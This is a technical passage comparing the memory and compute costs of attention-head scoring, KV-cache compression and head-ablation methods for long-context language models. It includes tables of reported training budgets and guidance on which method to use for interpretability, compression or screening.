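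Fast attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, avoid this by never storing the map. They work through the keys in blocks small enough for the GPU's fast on-chip memory. If $s_j$ is the match score of token *j*, the kernel keeps two running totals for each query:

$$N = \sum_j \exp(s_j)\,v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j \exp(s_j)$$

After the last block, $N/Z$ is exactly the head's usual output. (In practice, the kernel also subtracts the largest score so far to keep the numbers from getting too large.) A token's attention weight is $\exp(s_j)/Z$, which depends on the final value of $Z$, and by then the kernel has discarded the scores from earlier blocks. It stores only the outputs, which take 8 MiB per head in this example.

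Ablation and gate training need only the heads' outputs, so they can use kernels such as FlashAttention. Methods that rank tokens by attention also need the attention weights, so they can't use these kernels without changes. When Xiao and colleagues tested two such methods, H2O and TOVA, both ran out of memory while reading long prompts. Xiao and colleagues therefore processed most of each prompt with FlashAttention and treated the last 50 tokens as if the model had generated them, so that H2O and TOVA needed attention weights only for those tokens.

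The same approach works for scoring heads. A needle score uses only the answer tokens' rows of the map. One row takes 64 KiB, so the rows for a ten-token answer take 20 MiB per layer instead of 64 GiB. The researcher processes the prompt with a fast kernel, then computes these rows from the answer's queries and the cached keys. SnapKV and PyramidKV, a similar method that gives later layers smaller caches, use the same shortcut. Both rank tokens by the attention from the last 64 tokens of the prompt, according to Bhaskar and colleagues. Those rows take 128 MiB per layer in this example.

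LOCOS adds little to this cost. Calculating $W_O v_j$ for every token would produce 4,096 numbers per token for each head. But the score needs only its dot product with the answer's vector $u_y$, and

$$u_y \cdot W_O v_j = (W_O^{\top} u_y) \cdot v_j$$

The software can therefore calculate $W_O^{\top} u_y$ once per head and answer token, which gives 128 numbers, and compare it with the cached values.

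FastGen can run out of memory on long prompts because it compares full attention maps. Xiao and colleagues ran a community version of it on eight 80 GB A100s, and it ran out of memory beyond 24,000 tokens on Llama-2-7B and beyond 32,000 on Llama-3-8B. At 32,768 tokens, one layer's map nearly fills one of these GPUs, before counting temporary copies, the model's weights or the KV cache.

Bhaskar and colleagues could not test MoA, another method that limits some heads to nearby tokens, because it stores the full attention map and is hard to use beyond 8,000 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, a map takes 4 GiB per layer in a model with 32 heads per layer. Keeping the maps of 32 layers at once, such as for a backward pass, takes 128 GiB.

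Despite these failures, profiling doesn't always need much memory or time. Even when a score uses every row, a program can compute a few rows at a time, add them to a running total and discard them. Ghaddar and colleagues computed each of their six rankings from 64 prompts of 32,000 tokens in under an hour on eight A800s, GPUs similar to the A100. One of the rankings averages attention over all positions, and another uses gradients.

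### Reported budgets

The next table separates one-time work from work repeated for every request. The last column covers only the choice of heads or cache sizes. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

| Study and method | One-off work | Work on each request |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (DuoAttention) | 2,000 steps with one text each; several hours on eight A100s | None |
| Bhaskar and colleagues (PruLong) | 1,000 steps with 1,048,576 tokens each | None |
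| Du and colleagues (RLKV) | 185 steps with 32 problems each; 22–40 GPU-hours on two A100s | None |
| Ghaddar and colleagues (BOSCH) | Up to 200 evaluations per layer; up to 4–14 hours on eight A800s, depending on the model | None |
| Gema and colleagues (LOCOS) | One forward pass per test prompt | None |
| Go and Park (PeekKV) | None | A few decoding steps, then scoring |

RLKV's reported GPU-hours cover training the gates but probably leave out a large part of the work, which is selecting the training problems. To select them, Du and colleagues had each model attempt about 40,000 problems. By comparison, training generates a total of 23,680 solutions, four per problem. A team starting from scratch would also need GPU time for the selection step.

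BOSCH needs the most runs of any search in the table. The same settings on Llama-3-8B would allow 6,400 evaluations of 64 prompts each, or 409,600 runs. Restricting each KV group once on the same prompts would take 16,384 runs. The search also has to start again for each cache budget. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the four budgets that Ghaddar and colleagues tested could take up to 56 hours on eight GPUs.

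The reported timings also look too short. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, one evaluation took 2.2 seconds, so each GPU would have processed about 119,000 tokens a second. That would require more arithmetic than an A800 can do at its peak rate, unless the software reuses results from earlier evaluations. A team planning a search should first time one evaluation on its own hardware.

Trained gates are easier to reuse because changing the budget only requires moving the cut-off, although PruLong's gates work best at the budget used in training.

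### When one-off work pays off

A one-time computation matters less as the number of requests grows. Du and colleagues measured how long a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B took to solve 500 mathematical problems on one A100. It took 1,036 seconds with a full cache and 666 seconds with 40% of the KV groups restricted, with almost the same accuracy (79.4% and 79.6%). Most of the speedup came from using the freed memory to process 250 problems at once instead of 150.

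Using the gates saves 0.74 seconds per problem. Training them for this model took 40 GPU-hours, or 144,000 seconds, so the time saved would match the training time after about 195,000 similar problems, not counting the initial selection of problems. A busy service could reach that number quickly, but a research group running a few benchmarks might never reach it.

Restricting more heads saves more time, but the speedup is smaller than the theoretical one. With 60% of the groups restricted, the model ran 2.06 times as fast as with a full cache, not the theoretical 2.40, and accuracy fell to 73.8%. Du and colleagues attribute the shortfall in speed to the overhead of computing full and restricted attention separately.

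Choosing heads in advance also saves memory while the model processes the prompt, because streaming heads can discard tokens during this stage. Xiao and colleagues found that DuoAttention made prompt processing up to 1.63 times as fast on Llama-3-8B. PeekKV has to keep the whole prompt's cache until the model generates the first content token, so it can't lower peak memory during prompt processing and helps most when the answer is long.

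Bhaskar and colleagues compared PruLong with a version of PyramidKV that discards tokens after each chunk of the prompt. On recall tasks, with both methods keeping roughly 30% of the cache, PruLong's memory use peaked at 26.3 GiB and PyramidKV's at 33.7 GiB. PruLong also handled about a third more requests per second. The researchers warn that such measurements depend heavily on how well each method's software is optimised, so some of the difference may come from that.

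### Choosing a method

Checking the result also takes compute, and can take more than calculating the scores. Gema and colleagues used 800 held-out trials for each set of heads they removed. At that rate, testing the highest-ranked, lowest-ranked and random heads at three set sizes takes 8,000 trials, including 800 on the intact model.

To explain a behaviour, a researcher can start with gradients and remove only the most promising heads. In the worked case, computing the gradients and removing 50 heads one at a time took about 32,000 runs, a twentieth of the number needed to remove each head in turn. Attention scores make more sense for screening many models. Scoring 20 models takes 12,000 runs, less than a tenth of the number needed to restrict every KV group in one model. For compression, training gates is worth the extra compute if the model will serve many requests, because the training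 changes the model in nearly the same way as the engineer will.

| Purpose | First method | Check to run next | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a behaviour | Gradient estimate of each head's effect on the log-probability of the answer | Remove the top heads singly and together on new prompts, and compare them with random heads from the same layers | The top heads do no more damage than the random ones, or unrelated tasks suffer just as much |
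| Compressing a cache | Trained gates for KV groups | Restrict the lowest-ranked groups to the planned budget and test the model on the work it will do, including long answers | Needle scores hold up but scores on the real work fall, or a random choice of groups does as well |
| Screening many models | Attention from the answer tokens to the needle, computed only for those rows | Remove the top heads in two or three of the models, with random heads as a control | The top heads do no more damage than random ones, or a second set of prompts gives a very different list |
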